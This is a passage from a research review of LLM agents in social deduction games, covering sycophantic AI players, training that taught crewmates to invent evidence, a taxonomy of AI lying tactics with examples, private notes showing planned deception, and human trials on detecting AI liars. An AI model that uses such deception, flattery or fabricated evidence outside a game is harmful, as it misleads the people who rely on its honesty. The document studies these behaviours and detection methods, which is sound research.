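In the AI-only games, when a Llama model made all the decisions itself, without the factor graph, the 405-billion-parameter version won 10% of its games and the 70-billion version won 35%, although larger models usually play better. The researchers found in the chat logs that the larger model's Good players did what Evil players asked. When an Evil player said "I should be in the party", they let that player join the mission.

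They attribute this to sycophancy, which *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes as a tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively, even at the expense of accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes sycophancy largely to a common training method that rewards answers people rate highly, and so discourages dissent. For an assistant with one user, the main risk is a wrong answer. In Avalon, the assistant may also go along with its opponents, because two of the other five players want its team to lose and can make requests like anyone else.

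Larger models are not always easier to sway. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed to their peers to some degree, but the larger ones conformed less. It also describes worse news for the Good side from Qu and colleagues, who found that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more than peers who agreed on a right answer corrected them.

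Still, changing one's mind because of what others say is not always a mistake. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a model may also give way because it is unsure. At the start of a six-player game, three of a Good player's five companions are Good, so it makes sense to give some weight to what the others say. The Llama agents were wrong to give weight to a request made without evidence. People do this too. In the Werewolf games of *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), the human players scored as more compliant than the LLMs.

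Some cases are harder to excuse. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Werewolf game in which an LLM played the witch, a villager who learns each night whom the werewolves have attacked and can save that person. After the witch saved a villager, a werewolf claimed to have been the one attacked. The witch believed the werewolf, although it already knew whom they had attacked.

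*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models sometimes gave more weight to who was said to hold a belief than to the information it contained, and that they deferred most to human experts. If this also happens in games, an Evil player could gain an advantage just by claiming to be an Avalon expert.

GRAIL's design limits the damage a persuasive Evil player can do, because the chat can shift the prior only by $\beta$ and the vote follows the resulting belief. An LLM that receives good beliefs but makes its own decisions may ignore them. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave LLM agents in nine-player Werewolf a running estimate of everyone's role. Across 200 matched pairs of games, the village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39%. Yet the agents' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time,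 and giving the estimates to the werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why the win rate rose.

### Training a model to listen and speak

GRAIL's LLM never learns from the game whether its messages worked. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) centred their training on this kind of feedback in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simplified text version of Among Us with only AI players, in which four crewmates and one impostor move between rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or by voting out the impostor. When somebody finds a body, the players hold a short discussion and then vote.

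Rewarding a model for winning teaches it little about conversation, because a good message can come in a lost game and a useless one in a won game. So the researchers asked every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, how likely it was to vote for each player. These answers supplied two training signals. The first trains listening, by penalising a crewmate for giving the real impostor a low probability:

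$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau)$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the real impostor, $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard, and $\pi$ is the probability that the crewmate would cast that vote. The loss is 0.22 when this probability is 80% and 1.61 when it is 20%.

The second signal rewards speaking. Let $B$ be the sum of these probabilities over all living crewmates. The speaker's reward is the change in $B$ after its message. If three crewmates give the impostor 20%, 30% and 30% before the message and 50%, 40% and 30% after it, $B$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the speaker earns 0.4. Impostors train on the reverse signal, so they earn a reward when $B$ falls.

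Crewmates trained with both the listening and speaking signals won about twice as often as crewmates trained only to win. Most of the gain came from listening, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Once the models learned to use what they heard, the suspicions they already tended to voice became useful without any special reward. The crewmates also won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors trained specifically to beat them.

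Some of what the agents learned would be useless to a human partner. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. This won nearly every game until the impostor adapted, but a person who joined the team and spoke would have been voted out too. Keeping one crewmate's behaviour fixed prevented this, because the others had to make sense to a teammate who didn't share their convention.

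The speaking reward also encouraged messages that moved suspicion onto the impostor, whether or not they were true, and the crewmates often made up evidence. In one published game, Green says that Red killed Blue, but Blue is alive and speaks next. Red really was the impostor, and the crewmates voted Red out. Sarkar and colleagues consider the habit of making up evidence potentially dangerous outside the game and say that training for truthfulness should come next. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder also tended to back whatever accusation they heard, which sometimes helped the impostor.

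### What a human ally needs

Suppose a GRAIL agent has worked out that Eve is Good and is trying to get a human teammate to approve a team with her on it. "Eve is fine, trust me" gives the teammate little reason to believe the agent, because an Evil player could type the same words. "Each failed mission had exactly one of the two Evil players on it, so Eve can't be Evil" is a much better message, because the teammate can check it against the record and it holds no matter who says it. An argument from public facts lets a person act on an AI player's deduction without first deciding whether to trust that player.

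GRAIL is poorly equipped to make such arguments. The graph gives the LLM a number for each player with no explanation, and the instructions tell the LLM not to mention the numbers. The LLM then has to find its own reasons for the graph's conclusion. This may be why GRAIL often failed to explain itself persuasively even when its decisions were good, a weakness that Rahimirad and colleagues admit.

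It may also help explain some of GRAIL's false statements. An automatic check found claims that contradicted the game record in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama model and 25% with the smallest. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 20% to 33%. In one example from the paper, a player called Kira blames Jane for a failed mission that Jane wasn't on. This is a mistake by the program, but a human player will reasonably wonder whether Kira is lying to frame Jane. Invented evidence like Green's carries the same risk. It worked on AI crewmates, but a human ally who notices it has good reason to suspect Green, even though Green is the only player who is right.

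The agents' style also caused trouble. The three GRAIL agents in each game sounded alike and repeated themselves, and changing the setting that makes an LLM's wording more varied hardly helped. Some participants noticed that they were not talking to people. Song and colleagues similarly complain that LLM agents in Werewolf often give formulaic speeches, such as expressing regret over the latest death and calling for everyone to find the seer and the witch. The students who played with West and Fendt's bots particularly enjoyed blunt lines such as "reject this trash", which at least make the speaker's position clear to a teammate.

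Existing questionnaires only partly measure these needs. *CollabBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs work with different partners, includes a question on whether the AI gave people clear, usable information, which would also be useful to ask after a game of Avalon. Its trust section covers whether the AI listened to requests and acted on them. The Llama agents that let Evil players join missions would have scored well on that question. But a good ally in Avalon sometimes has to refuse a request from a player who is in fact on its own side, and explain why clearly enough that the refusal doesn't look like sabotage.

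## How do AI players lie?

GRAIL's false statements were probably mistakes, but an AI player with a werewolf or impostor role has a reason to mislead people, and it can do so without saying anything false. The table lists the main forms of deception. The Among Us examples come from *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) and *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The two Blood on the Clocktower examples come from *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026).

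| Form | What the player does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False role claim | Pretends to hold another role | The Demon, who leads the evil team in Blood on the Clocktower, claims to be the Investigator, a good role |
| Alibi | Gives a false account of where it was or what it was doing | "I was in Medbay the whole time", from an impostor who was in Electrical after a kill |
| Misdirected blame | Turns suspicion on an innocent player | "Maybe we should watch Jason closely", from an impostor |
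| Omission | Leaves out a fact that matters | "I finished my tasks quickly", from an impostor who doesn't mention a kill nearby |
| Equivocation | Misleads with vague or evasive words that are not strictly false | "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" |
| Sacrifice | Gives up a teammate to gain credit | "I'm expendable", from an evil player inviting an accusation from its own side |

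These forms of deception carry different risks. Anyone who was in Medbay can expose a player who falsely claims to have been there, while leaving out information gives the other players nothing to contradict. A sacrifice loses the team a member, but it can earn more trust than any statement could.

### Vague answers or outright lies?

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-only games of Among Us, each with four to eight players. Every player used Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Whenever a player reported a body or called a meeting, the survivors spoke in three rounds and then voted. Google's Gemini then sorted the messages by type of deception. On a test sample of 50, Gemini agreed with two human coders 86% of the time, and the coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

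Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive messages, outright falsehoods only 2.2%, and omissions 0.7%. The rest were incomplete or impossible to classify. None of these forms predicted who won. Equivocation did increase with the number of players voted out (a correlation of 0.57), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But a game with more votes also has more meetings, and so more messages of every kind, which could produce the same correlation without any change in how the impostors talked.

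Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training explains the pattern, because it penalises overt falsehoods but not hedging. That is plausible, but the labels could also explain it. The paper lists three forms of deception and a fourth label for unreadable text, but none for honest messages, and it reports results for crewmates as well as impostors. About 98% of all messages were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which are neither true nor false. If Gemini had to label such a suggestion as a form of deception, equivocation would be the natural choice.

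Ahn and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their Among Us players used GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B, and the published counts for 192 games add up to 4,492 instances of verbal deception by impostors. Of these, 92% were falsehoods, 7% were concealment and 1% were equivocation. In half of the impostor set-ups, the instructions described the player as a skilled liar and explained how to build an alibi, which may have raised the share of falsehoods. But falsehoods still made up 91% to 98% of verbal deception for each of the six models analysed in further games, where the impostors' instructions gave only the rules and their role.

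Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ahn and colleagues count the remark about Jason as a falsehood because it frames an innocent player, whereas another coder might call it equivocation. But even if only invented alibis and sightings count as lies, the 192 games contained 1,061 lies and 344 hedges and other vague remarks, a ratio of about three to one. The preference for equivocation therefore appears to be specific to Llama 3.2, or a result of how Gemini labelled its messages, rather than a general tendency of AI players.

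### Deceiving without words

Ahn and colleagues built their version of Among Us in Minecraft, a 3D video game, so that impostors could also mislead others by where they went and what they did. The players were vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Two impostors and six crewmates moved around a map and could talk only in meetings. The models were poor at finding their way by sight. When impostors had only a first-person view, they made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments every player also received a running list of the others' last known positions.

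Two of the researchers studied 48 games and identified 23 forms of deception, 11 of them wordless. In a typical sequence, an impostor stands at a console pretending to do a task, follows a crewmate, checks that nobody is watching, kills the crewmate and leaves. It may later walk past the body without reporting it. It may also report its own kill; one impostor wrote in its private notes that doing so would help it "control the narrative and deflect suspicion".

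An LLM then labelled the rest of the games. Its agreement with the human annotators was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.79.

Across the 192 games, winning correlated most strongly with killing only when no witness was near (0.43), followed by fleeing afterwards (0.41). False alibis had almost no correlation with winning (−0.02). Impostors win mainly by killing, so any measure that counts their successful kills will be higher in games they win. The correlations therefore don't show that movement deceives better than speech. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they label as deception may be competent play.

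They also ran a tournament of 1,152 games among 12 models. The three best impostors pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game and the three worst 1.9 times, although faking tasks had shown no clear link with winning in the 192 earlier games. Part of the gap may come from the labelling, because the judge could read a private line in which each impostor stated the purpose of its move, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in". Fake tasks would have been harder for the judge to identify when a model didn't state its motive. Among the best impostors, Gemini 3 Flash won 71% of its games in that role and relied most on blending in, while Kimi K2.5 won 67% and relied most on verbal lies.

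Results from *Hoodwinked*, a text game that O'Gara introduced in 2023, had suggested that speech mattered more than actions. According to Ahn and colleagues' summary, stronger models deceived better mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion.

### Do the words give a werewolf away?

If AI players lie in recognisable ways, their opponents could learn to spot the lies. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lying in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared 1,394 messages from ordinary werewolves with 1,791 from ordinary villagers. They left out players with special roles, who talk differently for reasons unrelated to lying. A seer, for instance, has checks to report.

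Cui and colleagues compared werewolves with villagers and did not check whether any message was true. This is not quite the same as comparing liars with truth-tellers, because werewolves can state facts and villagers can be wrong.

Werewolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the model and message length, but they are tiny. A random werewolf message has a higher certainty score than a random villager message about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Werewolves also referred to other players more and used fewer aggressive words. The two roles did not reliably differ in their use of defensive words.

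A single word, *tai* ("too"), accounted for nearly all of the extra emotional language that werewolves seemed to use. Without it, the adjusted gap fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary hits per 100 words. One werewolf had used *tai* to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence more than an expression of feeling.

Human readers found clearer signs than the word counts showed. Three people familiar with Werewolf rated 392 messages from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them. Werewolves scored 0.42 points higher for over-explaining themselves, 0.32 for presenting themselves as fair or reliable, 0.26 for talking about themselves and 0.19 for emotional emphasis. They did not score higher for making confident claims on thin evidence, even though they used more words expressing certainty. Their scores for empty appeals to trust or loyalty did not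 reliably differ either.

These signs help only a little in judging a single message. Five LLM judges, each given two labelled examples from each side, told werewolves from villagers correctly 61% to 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a game like these, a villager faces 11 other players, four of them on the werewolf side. If a judge were right 65% of the time about both sides, its accusation would raise the accused player's chance of being a werewolf from 36% to 51%.

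Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier is detecting lies. Text classifiers separated the werewolf side from ordinary villagers 88% of the time, but classifiers of the same kind separated ordinary villagers from the special roles on the villagers' side 90% of the time. The classifiers may have learned how different roles talk instead of how liars talk.

Cui and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the discussion the same and changed only the instructions. Six models wrote a message for the same point in a game, once as a villager and once as a werewolf who had to speak like a villager. As werewolves, they used more words that express certainty, and the increase was about twice the gap in the real games. The role and the speaking instructions changed together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and people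 might show the same signs when they play werewolves.

### The Demon who posed as an Investigator

The simpler impostors in Minecraft showed limited teamwork. They often backed up each other's stories, and they accused their own partner 92 times in 192 games, but the judge found only one planned sacrifice of a teammate. In Patel's Blood on the Clocktower games, published in November 2026, newer models did this more skillfully.

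Clocktower resembles Werewolf, but every player has a special power. The Demon kills at night and has helpers called minions, and the good team has to execute the Demon. Patel ran 386 games without human players, between teams each made up of copies of a single model. The best model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which finished about 430 Elo points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

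Elo is a rating system from chess that turns a difference in points into an expected win rate:

$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-430/400}}\approx 0.92$$

The ratings therefore predict that Astra would beat Opus 4.6 in about 92% of games. This figure is not a count of results from games between the two models.

In one game, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

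The Undertaker is a good player who learns the true role of anyone the group executes. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him. Later the Undertaker truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron, and concluded that "Harper's ping was real". Harper became the most trusted player and killed the good players one by one until evil won.

The plan worked because the Undertaker's evidence was true. It showed that Harper knew who was evil, but the Demon knows that as well as any Investigator does. How far the good players should have trusted Harper depended on how often Demons accuse their own minions. Suppose they began by thinking Harper equally likely to be an honest Investigator or the Demon, and that a real Investigator would always have named Alex. If Demons accuse their own minion 10% of the time, the confirmation should raise the chance that Harper is honest to 1 / (1 +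 0.1), or 91%. If they do it half the time, the chance is 67%. The sacrifice is most convincing when it is rare, so players who meet these models often should learn to discount it.

The 92% figure measures both lying and catching liars, because each model also plays on the good team. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of Patel's results, reports that the advantage of OpenAI's models comes mostly from playing good, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that they are nearly equal to Anthropic's models at lying. So Astra's lead doesn't show that it is a much better liar than its rivals. Identical copies may also coordinate more easily with each other than an AI would with a human partner, since each copy is likely to understand the purpose of a plan like Alex's immediately.

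### Does the model intend to deceive?

Milkowski and Weninger call their impostors "strategic misleaders" but conclude that the models' deception is not deliberate lying. They argue that a model may give a vague answer because of how it was trained, rather than to mislead the listener. That may be true of many of Llama 3.2's messages, but it is harder to apply to Alex's plan, which described what false belief the Undertaker would form and how.

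An AI werewolf is playing the role it was given, but it is more like a poker player bluffing than an actor playing Iago. The actor deceives no one when he lies to Othello on stage, because the lines are fixed and the audience knows the story. The poker player wants the opponent to believe something false and will stop bluffing if it stops working. Nobody has written the AI werewolf's lines, and the other players do come away with a false belief. In many of the Minecraft games, the impostors had instructions to avoid being discovered but no advice on how to lie, and they still invented alibis.

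The model deceives because of its role, but that doesn't make the deception any less deliberate. A player intends to deceive, in a modest sense, if it chooses a message because it expects the message to give somebody a false belief. Intent in this sense doesn't show whether the model has feelings about lying, or whether it would lie without a role card that rewards it.

To apply this definition, researchers need to know what effect a player expected its words to have. Many LLM players write private notes, which the other players can't see, before they speak or act. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, which reports on LLMs playing Werewolf, pairs each public message with the player's private thoughts. A researcher can then compare what happened in the game, what the player wrote privately and what it said publicly. Suppose an impostor says it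 was in Medbay when the game record shows it was in Electrical. If it wrote in its notes that it killed someone in Electrical and needs an alibi, it planned the lie. If it wrote that it was in Medbay, it has probably lost track of where it was.

Private notes can also reveal deception that uses true statements. In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil and the good team had correctly identified the Demon. One minion had the power to become the new Demon if the old one died, and noted privately that the "town wouldn't have any way to know". Publicly, the minion joined in: "Kill him! He's the Demon!" The accusation was true, and only the notes show its purpose. The minion added that if the game continued after the execution, the group should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, a good role whose execution makes the good team lose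 at once. The Saint agreed, sure that the game was about to end.

The notes are limited evidence because they are more text from the same model and need not match the process that chose the public message. They can include a reason that played no part in the choice or omit the one that did. The way researchers ask for them can also affect what the notes contain. Ahn and colleagues had impostors state the intent behind their moves, and a model that has to state an intent will usually produce one, even for aimless movement. The absence of a plan in the notes doesn't show that a player was honest.

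Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) instead looked inside the model, and detected deception in Among Us from its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the lie changes with it. One reason Alex gave for offering to die was that an Undertaker might confirm the accusation. A researcher could replay that moment many times, with and without an Undertaker among the possible roles. If that reason was real, the offer should be less common in the replays without an Undertaker.

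## Do human players fall for it?

Trials of AI liars against people have produced very different results. In one, an AI werewolf won about as often as a human one. In another, people beat their AI opponents in almost nine games out of ten. Most of the trials count wins, which only indirectly measure whether people believed the AI, because a werewolf with an unconvincing story can still win if the villagers suspect each other.

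### An AI werewolf among six people

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from a trial by Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, first released in 2023. Their starting point was that LLMs are predictable players. On the first night, when the werewolves have no reason to prefer one victim over another, a plain LLM had a clear bias towards killing Player 0. A doctor who noticed this could protect Player 0 every time.

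Their agent therefore chooses among several options instead of acting on the LLM's first idea. The LLM sorts the information from the game into facts, likely truths and likely lies, guesses everyone's role, and writes three different options. In one example, a werewolf could claim to be the seer and accuse player 1, turn suspicion on players 2 and 3, or say little and watch. A small neural network picks one of the three. It learned to choose by playing against earlier versions of itself and against LLM agents with fixed styles, such as a quiet follower and an aggressive accuser. The researchers trained it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and used no human games.

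The trial had 160 participants. 20 groups of seven each played 30 games with two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. All seven players were human in ten of those games, the trained agent replaced one person in another ten, and a simpler LLM agent without the trained network replaced one person in the other ten. The remaining 20 participants each played ten games with six copies of the trained agent. Each win rate in the table comes from 100 games. The villagers' side includes the seer and the doctor.

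| Who took the seventh seat | Villager, with six people | Werewolf, with six people | Villager, with six trained agents | Werewolf, with six trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% | 30% | 70% |
| Simpler LLM agent | 29% | 54% | 25% | 61% |
| A person | 38% | 66% | 28% | 67% |

When playing with people, the trained agent did about as well as a person in both roles. But 100 games are too few to measure the difference precisely. The true gap between their win rates as werewolves could be anywhere from about 12 percentage points in the person's favour to 14 in the agent's. Results varied by chance even in the all-human games, where it shouldn't matter which player is followed. The werewolves won 66% of the games in which that player was a werewolf and 62% of those in which that player was a villager.

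The standard for human participants was also modest. They had to be adults and fluent in English, but the paper mentions no requirement for skill at Werewolf.

A werewolf's win doesn't show that anyone believed what it said, because the werewolves also choose whom to kill and how to vote. Xu and colleagues tried to separate these effects in games between AI players. The trained agent won 70% of its games as a werewolf. It won 66% when its network chose its kills and votes but not its statements, and 61% when the network chose nothing. Better-chosen statements may therefore account for a little under half of the improvement, although the differences are small compared with their margins of error.

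The format probably helped the liars too. Each player spoke once a day, in text and in a fixed order. The paper describes a werewolf agent that spoke last, claimed to be the seer and accused an innocent player, so nobody could reply before the vote. In an ordinary face-to-face game, the real seer would have interrupted. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) similarly argue in *Hidden in Plain Text* that taking turns may favour LLM agents and greatly limits how players can interact.

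More questions might have exposed the agent, which had trouble keeping its story consistent. As a werewolf, it sometimes revealed its role by accident because it had to reason as a werewolf and then speak as a villager. It could also claim to be the doctor one day and say the next that it had no information from the night. Xu and colleagues report that both mistakes were less common when the network chose from several options.

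*Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from a smaller trial in Avalon. Ten people played a total of 30 six-player games, with one person and five AI agents in each, and the agents' win rate was comparable to the people's. Thirty games are too few to rule out a considerable difference in skill.

### Lying with a partner

Werewolves and Evil players usually have to lie as a team. In *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, people played Avalon online with zero, one or two AI agents on the Evil team, assigned at random. According to the abstract, Evil teams that included AI did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one person and one AI did especially badly. The abstract gives no win rates, number of games or model name, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

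The order of the three conditions is still interesting. If AI agents were simply worse liars than people, a team with two of them should do worse than a team with one. Unless the difference between those two conditions is due to chance, something about the partnership itself must have caused trouble.

Playing Fail cards shows why such a partnership is difficult. Suppose both Evil players in a five-player game are on a three-person mission. They want exactly one Fail card to turn up. Two Fails would also sabotage the mission, but the third member, who is Good, would then know who both Evil players are, and everyone would know that the two players left behind are Good. With no Fails, Good wins the mission. The partners can't settle this in advance, because the whole table hears everything they say. If each plays Fail with probability $p$, independently of the other, the chance of exactly one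 Fail is

$$2p(1-p)\le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So they get the result they want at most half the time.

Experienced partners can do better with a convention, such as having whoever sits closer to the leader play Fail. Two copies of the same model might choose the same convention without discussing it, but a person and an AI who have just met probably won't.

The same difficulty arises in conversation, where players have less time to think. When one partner invents an excuse, the other must decide whether to support it, knowing that if they do so too eagerly, other players will link the two. Sometimes it is better to turn on the partner. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an agent voted against its fellow werewolf, whom the seer had accused, because defending a player under such heavy suspicion would have looked bad. A human partner might not recognise the plan and might retaliate, which could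 expose them both.

But mixed pairs don't always fail. When the trained agent played as a werewolf in a game with six people, its partner was always human, and these pairs won about as often as two people did. In a small trial in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, a human werewolf with an LLM partner won eight games out of ten, although the villagers were all LLMs. The rules may explain some of the difference from *Secret Robot*. Werewolves can coordinate a little in private every night. In Xu and colleagues' version, one proposes a victim and the other sees the proposal before making the final choice. Under Avalon's usual rules, the Evil players learn who their partners are but can't communicate privately after that.

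### Why people won nine games in ten

The most lopsided result comes from a game without secret roles. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published report with data from January and February 2026, is about So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Four players place coloured chips on piles and try to capture them. They can promise each other anything, but only one can win, so every alliance must eventually end.

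LLMs first played 146 games without people. In the longest version of the game, Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the time, partly through a trick it called the "alliance bank". It offered to keep another player's chips safe, promised to return them, and then announced that the bank had closed.

The game then opened to the public, and each person played against three AIs. People won 535 of 605 completed games, or 88.4%, whereas four equally good players would each win 25% of the time. The report concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on people.

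Its own data suggest a different explanation, which is that the AI players mostly attacked each other. When an AI player captured a pile and could harm someone, it chose another AI 86% of the time. With everyone still in the game, each AI has two AI opponents and one human opponent, so choosing at random would mean harming another AI only 67% of the time. The AI players weakened each other, and the person could then eliminate whoever was left. Elsewhere, the report names this infighting as the main reason people won, rather than any special skill at detecting lies.

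Gemini's drop from 70% to 3.7% when people joined is also less dramatic than it sounds. People lost only 11.6% of the games, which left the three AI players an average of 3.9% each, so Gemini did about as well as a typical AI player. People had little opportunity to fall for Gemini's best trick, since the AI players mentioned the "alliance bank" only seven times in all these games.

Only about a tenth of the 6,047 sessions ended in a completed game, so the win rate would be too high if losing players tended to leave. The report's evidence against this is that the person had already been eliminated in only 20 of 2,900 abandoned sessions. But a player can be in a hopeless position long before being eliminated, and in 98% of those sessions nobody had been eliminated yet.

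Counting unfinished games as losses would lower the win rate considerably. About 1,117 sessions reached the twentieth turn. If everyone who left after that would have lost, people would have won roughly 48% of those games, still almost twice the 25% expected from equal players. The figure is approximate because a short game can end before turn 20. If everyone who left after taking even one turn would have lost, the win rate would fall to 15%, but that is hard to believe because most people who leave a free online game early are probably bored or busy. People were very likely better than these AI players, but how much better is less certain than the 88.4% win rate suggests.

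The report also refers to 605 human players, but 605 is the number of completed games. Someone who enjoyed winning could have played many times, so there may have been far fewer people. A few skilled regulars would raise the win rate and make it look more precise than it is.

### Can people pick out the liar?

A more direct test is to ask people who is lying. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) did this at an Italian science festival in *RogueAI*. Each player acted as a detective and could ask up to four questions to each of two chatbots suspected of the same crime. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had instructions to persuade the detective to shut down the other one. One had to answer truthfully, while the other was free to lie whenever lying might help.

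Players identified the liar in 235 of 415 completed sessions, or 56.6% (95% range about 52% to 61%), which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions didn't clearly help, as players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time.

The liar's answers did contain clues. About 30% of them included a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 17% of the truthful chatbot's answers, and the liar asked the detective a question in return three times as often. A simple statistical classifier using only answer length, hedges, question marks and ellipses identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Even choosing whoever used fewer words identified the liar in 60.8% of sessions.

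This comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the classifier learned from hundreds of sessions in which the liar was already marked, while a festival visitor had a handful of answers and no training. But it shows that the sessions contained clues to who was lying, and that people were looking for something else. They tended to ask both chatbots the same questions, check details of the crime or make accusations. Sessions with a direct accusation ended in a correct verdict 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for sessions without one. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the players who made accusations had already made up their minds, and that an accusation also gave the liar a chance to deny it convincingly.

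RogueAI lacks some features of a full social deduction game. The detective has no teammates to consult and no votes or failed missions to check the suspects' statements against. But the detective only has to choose between two suspects, which is easier than a villager's task of finding two liars among six other players. Because no people played the liar, the trial can't show whether GPT-4.1 was harder to catch than a human would have been.

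*MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts how much each player suspects every other player. Before it speaks, it compares many combinations of accusations, support and role claims, and picks the one it expects to lower the group's total suspicion of it the most. Eight volunteers each played ten games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version with a single night and a single vote, alongside four AI players. They voted for this agent less often than for the others. Good lies may not fully explain this, because the agent tries to avoid suspicion even when its role gives it nothing to hide.

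### Fooling a detector is easier to measure

Testing people is slow, so some researchers use a program to find the liars instead. Kao and colleagues ran 35 games of Mafia in which every player used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compared them with 28 human games from an earlier dataset. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript with the roles removed and named two suspects, which matched the number of mafiosi in each game. It identified at least one mafioso in 52.3% of the LLM transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that LLMs deceive better than people.

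The sample is too small to support this. Each game was counted once for every day it lasted, so the 35 LLM games became 111 transcripts and the 28 human games became 87. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the 6.3-point gap would be only 0.9 standard errors. The human games also had slightly fewer players, so a random guess would catch at least one mafioso 40.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% in the LLM games. Subtracting those baselines reduces the gap to 3.8 points. By the fourth day the detector did better on the LLM games, with seven out of nine correct against five out of eight, although the abstract says that the result holds regardless of the day.

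Even a much larger sample wouldn't show that the LLMs could fool people. The GPT-4o players averaged 110 words per message and the human players six. A typical LLM game contained almost 30,000 words, compared with about 430 in a human one. The discussions in an LLM game lasted about eight minutes in all, enough time to read 2,000 words at 250 words a minute. The GPT-4o mafiosi blended in with other GPT-4o players who wrote just as much, but any one of them would have stood out immediately among people.

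The detector can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how well the mafiosi lie. If innocent players behave suspiciously, it will accuse them. In one game it accused Ronny, a bystander, partly because he was defensive and tried to redirect suspicion. The detector also reads a finished transcript, so it can't ask Ronny a question and see how he answers, as a suspicious player would.

Fluent conversation may not be enough to win. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared LLMs with rule-based players and human games in Secret Hitler, and found that the models' strategy was weaker than their conversation. Someone who reads a transcript and judges mainly by the conversation could miss that weakness, but opponents could still exploit it.

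### Why the results differ

The results may depend on how often the game lets people test a lie. Xu and colleagues' werewolf had to make one statement a day and did well. In So Long Sucker, where a long game lasted about 55 turns and anyone could see who had broken a promise, the AI players lost badly. Avalon's votes and missions also leave a record that a false story has to fit. But the festival players in *RogueAI* got no better with more questions, so more chances to test a liar may help only if people know what to look for. This is a guess, because the trials differ in many other ways.

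The studies also differ in what they compare the AI with. We can only judge whether an AI deceives people as well as a person does by putting both in the same position against human opponents, as Xu and colleagues' trial and *Secret Robot* did. In Light and colleagues' trial, people and AI agents played the same roles under the same rules, but nearly everyone they had to deceive was an AI agent. The So Long Sucker data contain no games between four people, so we don't know how one good player would have done against three careless human opponents who kept attacking each other.

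The studies also differed in what people knew about their opponents. In Xu and colleagues' trial, people knew which player was the AI, and the consent form warned them that it might lie. The players of So Long Sucker and *RogueAI* also knew they faced machines. People who know this may examine an AI's statements more closely, or they may underestimate it. The trial of GRAIL in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* concealed its AI players, but the humans in that trial played the deceivers.

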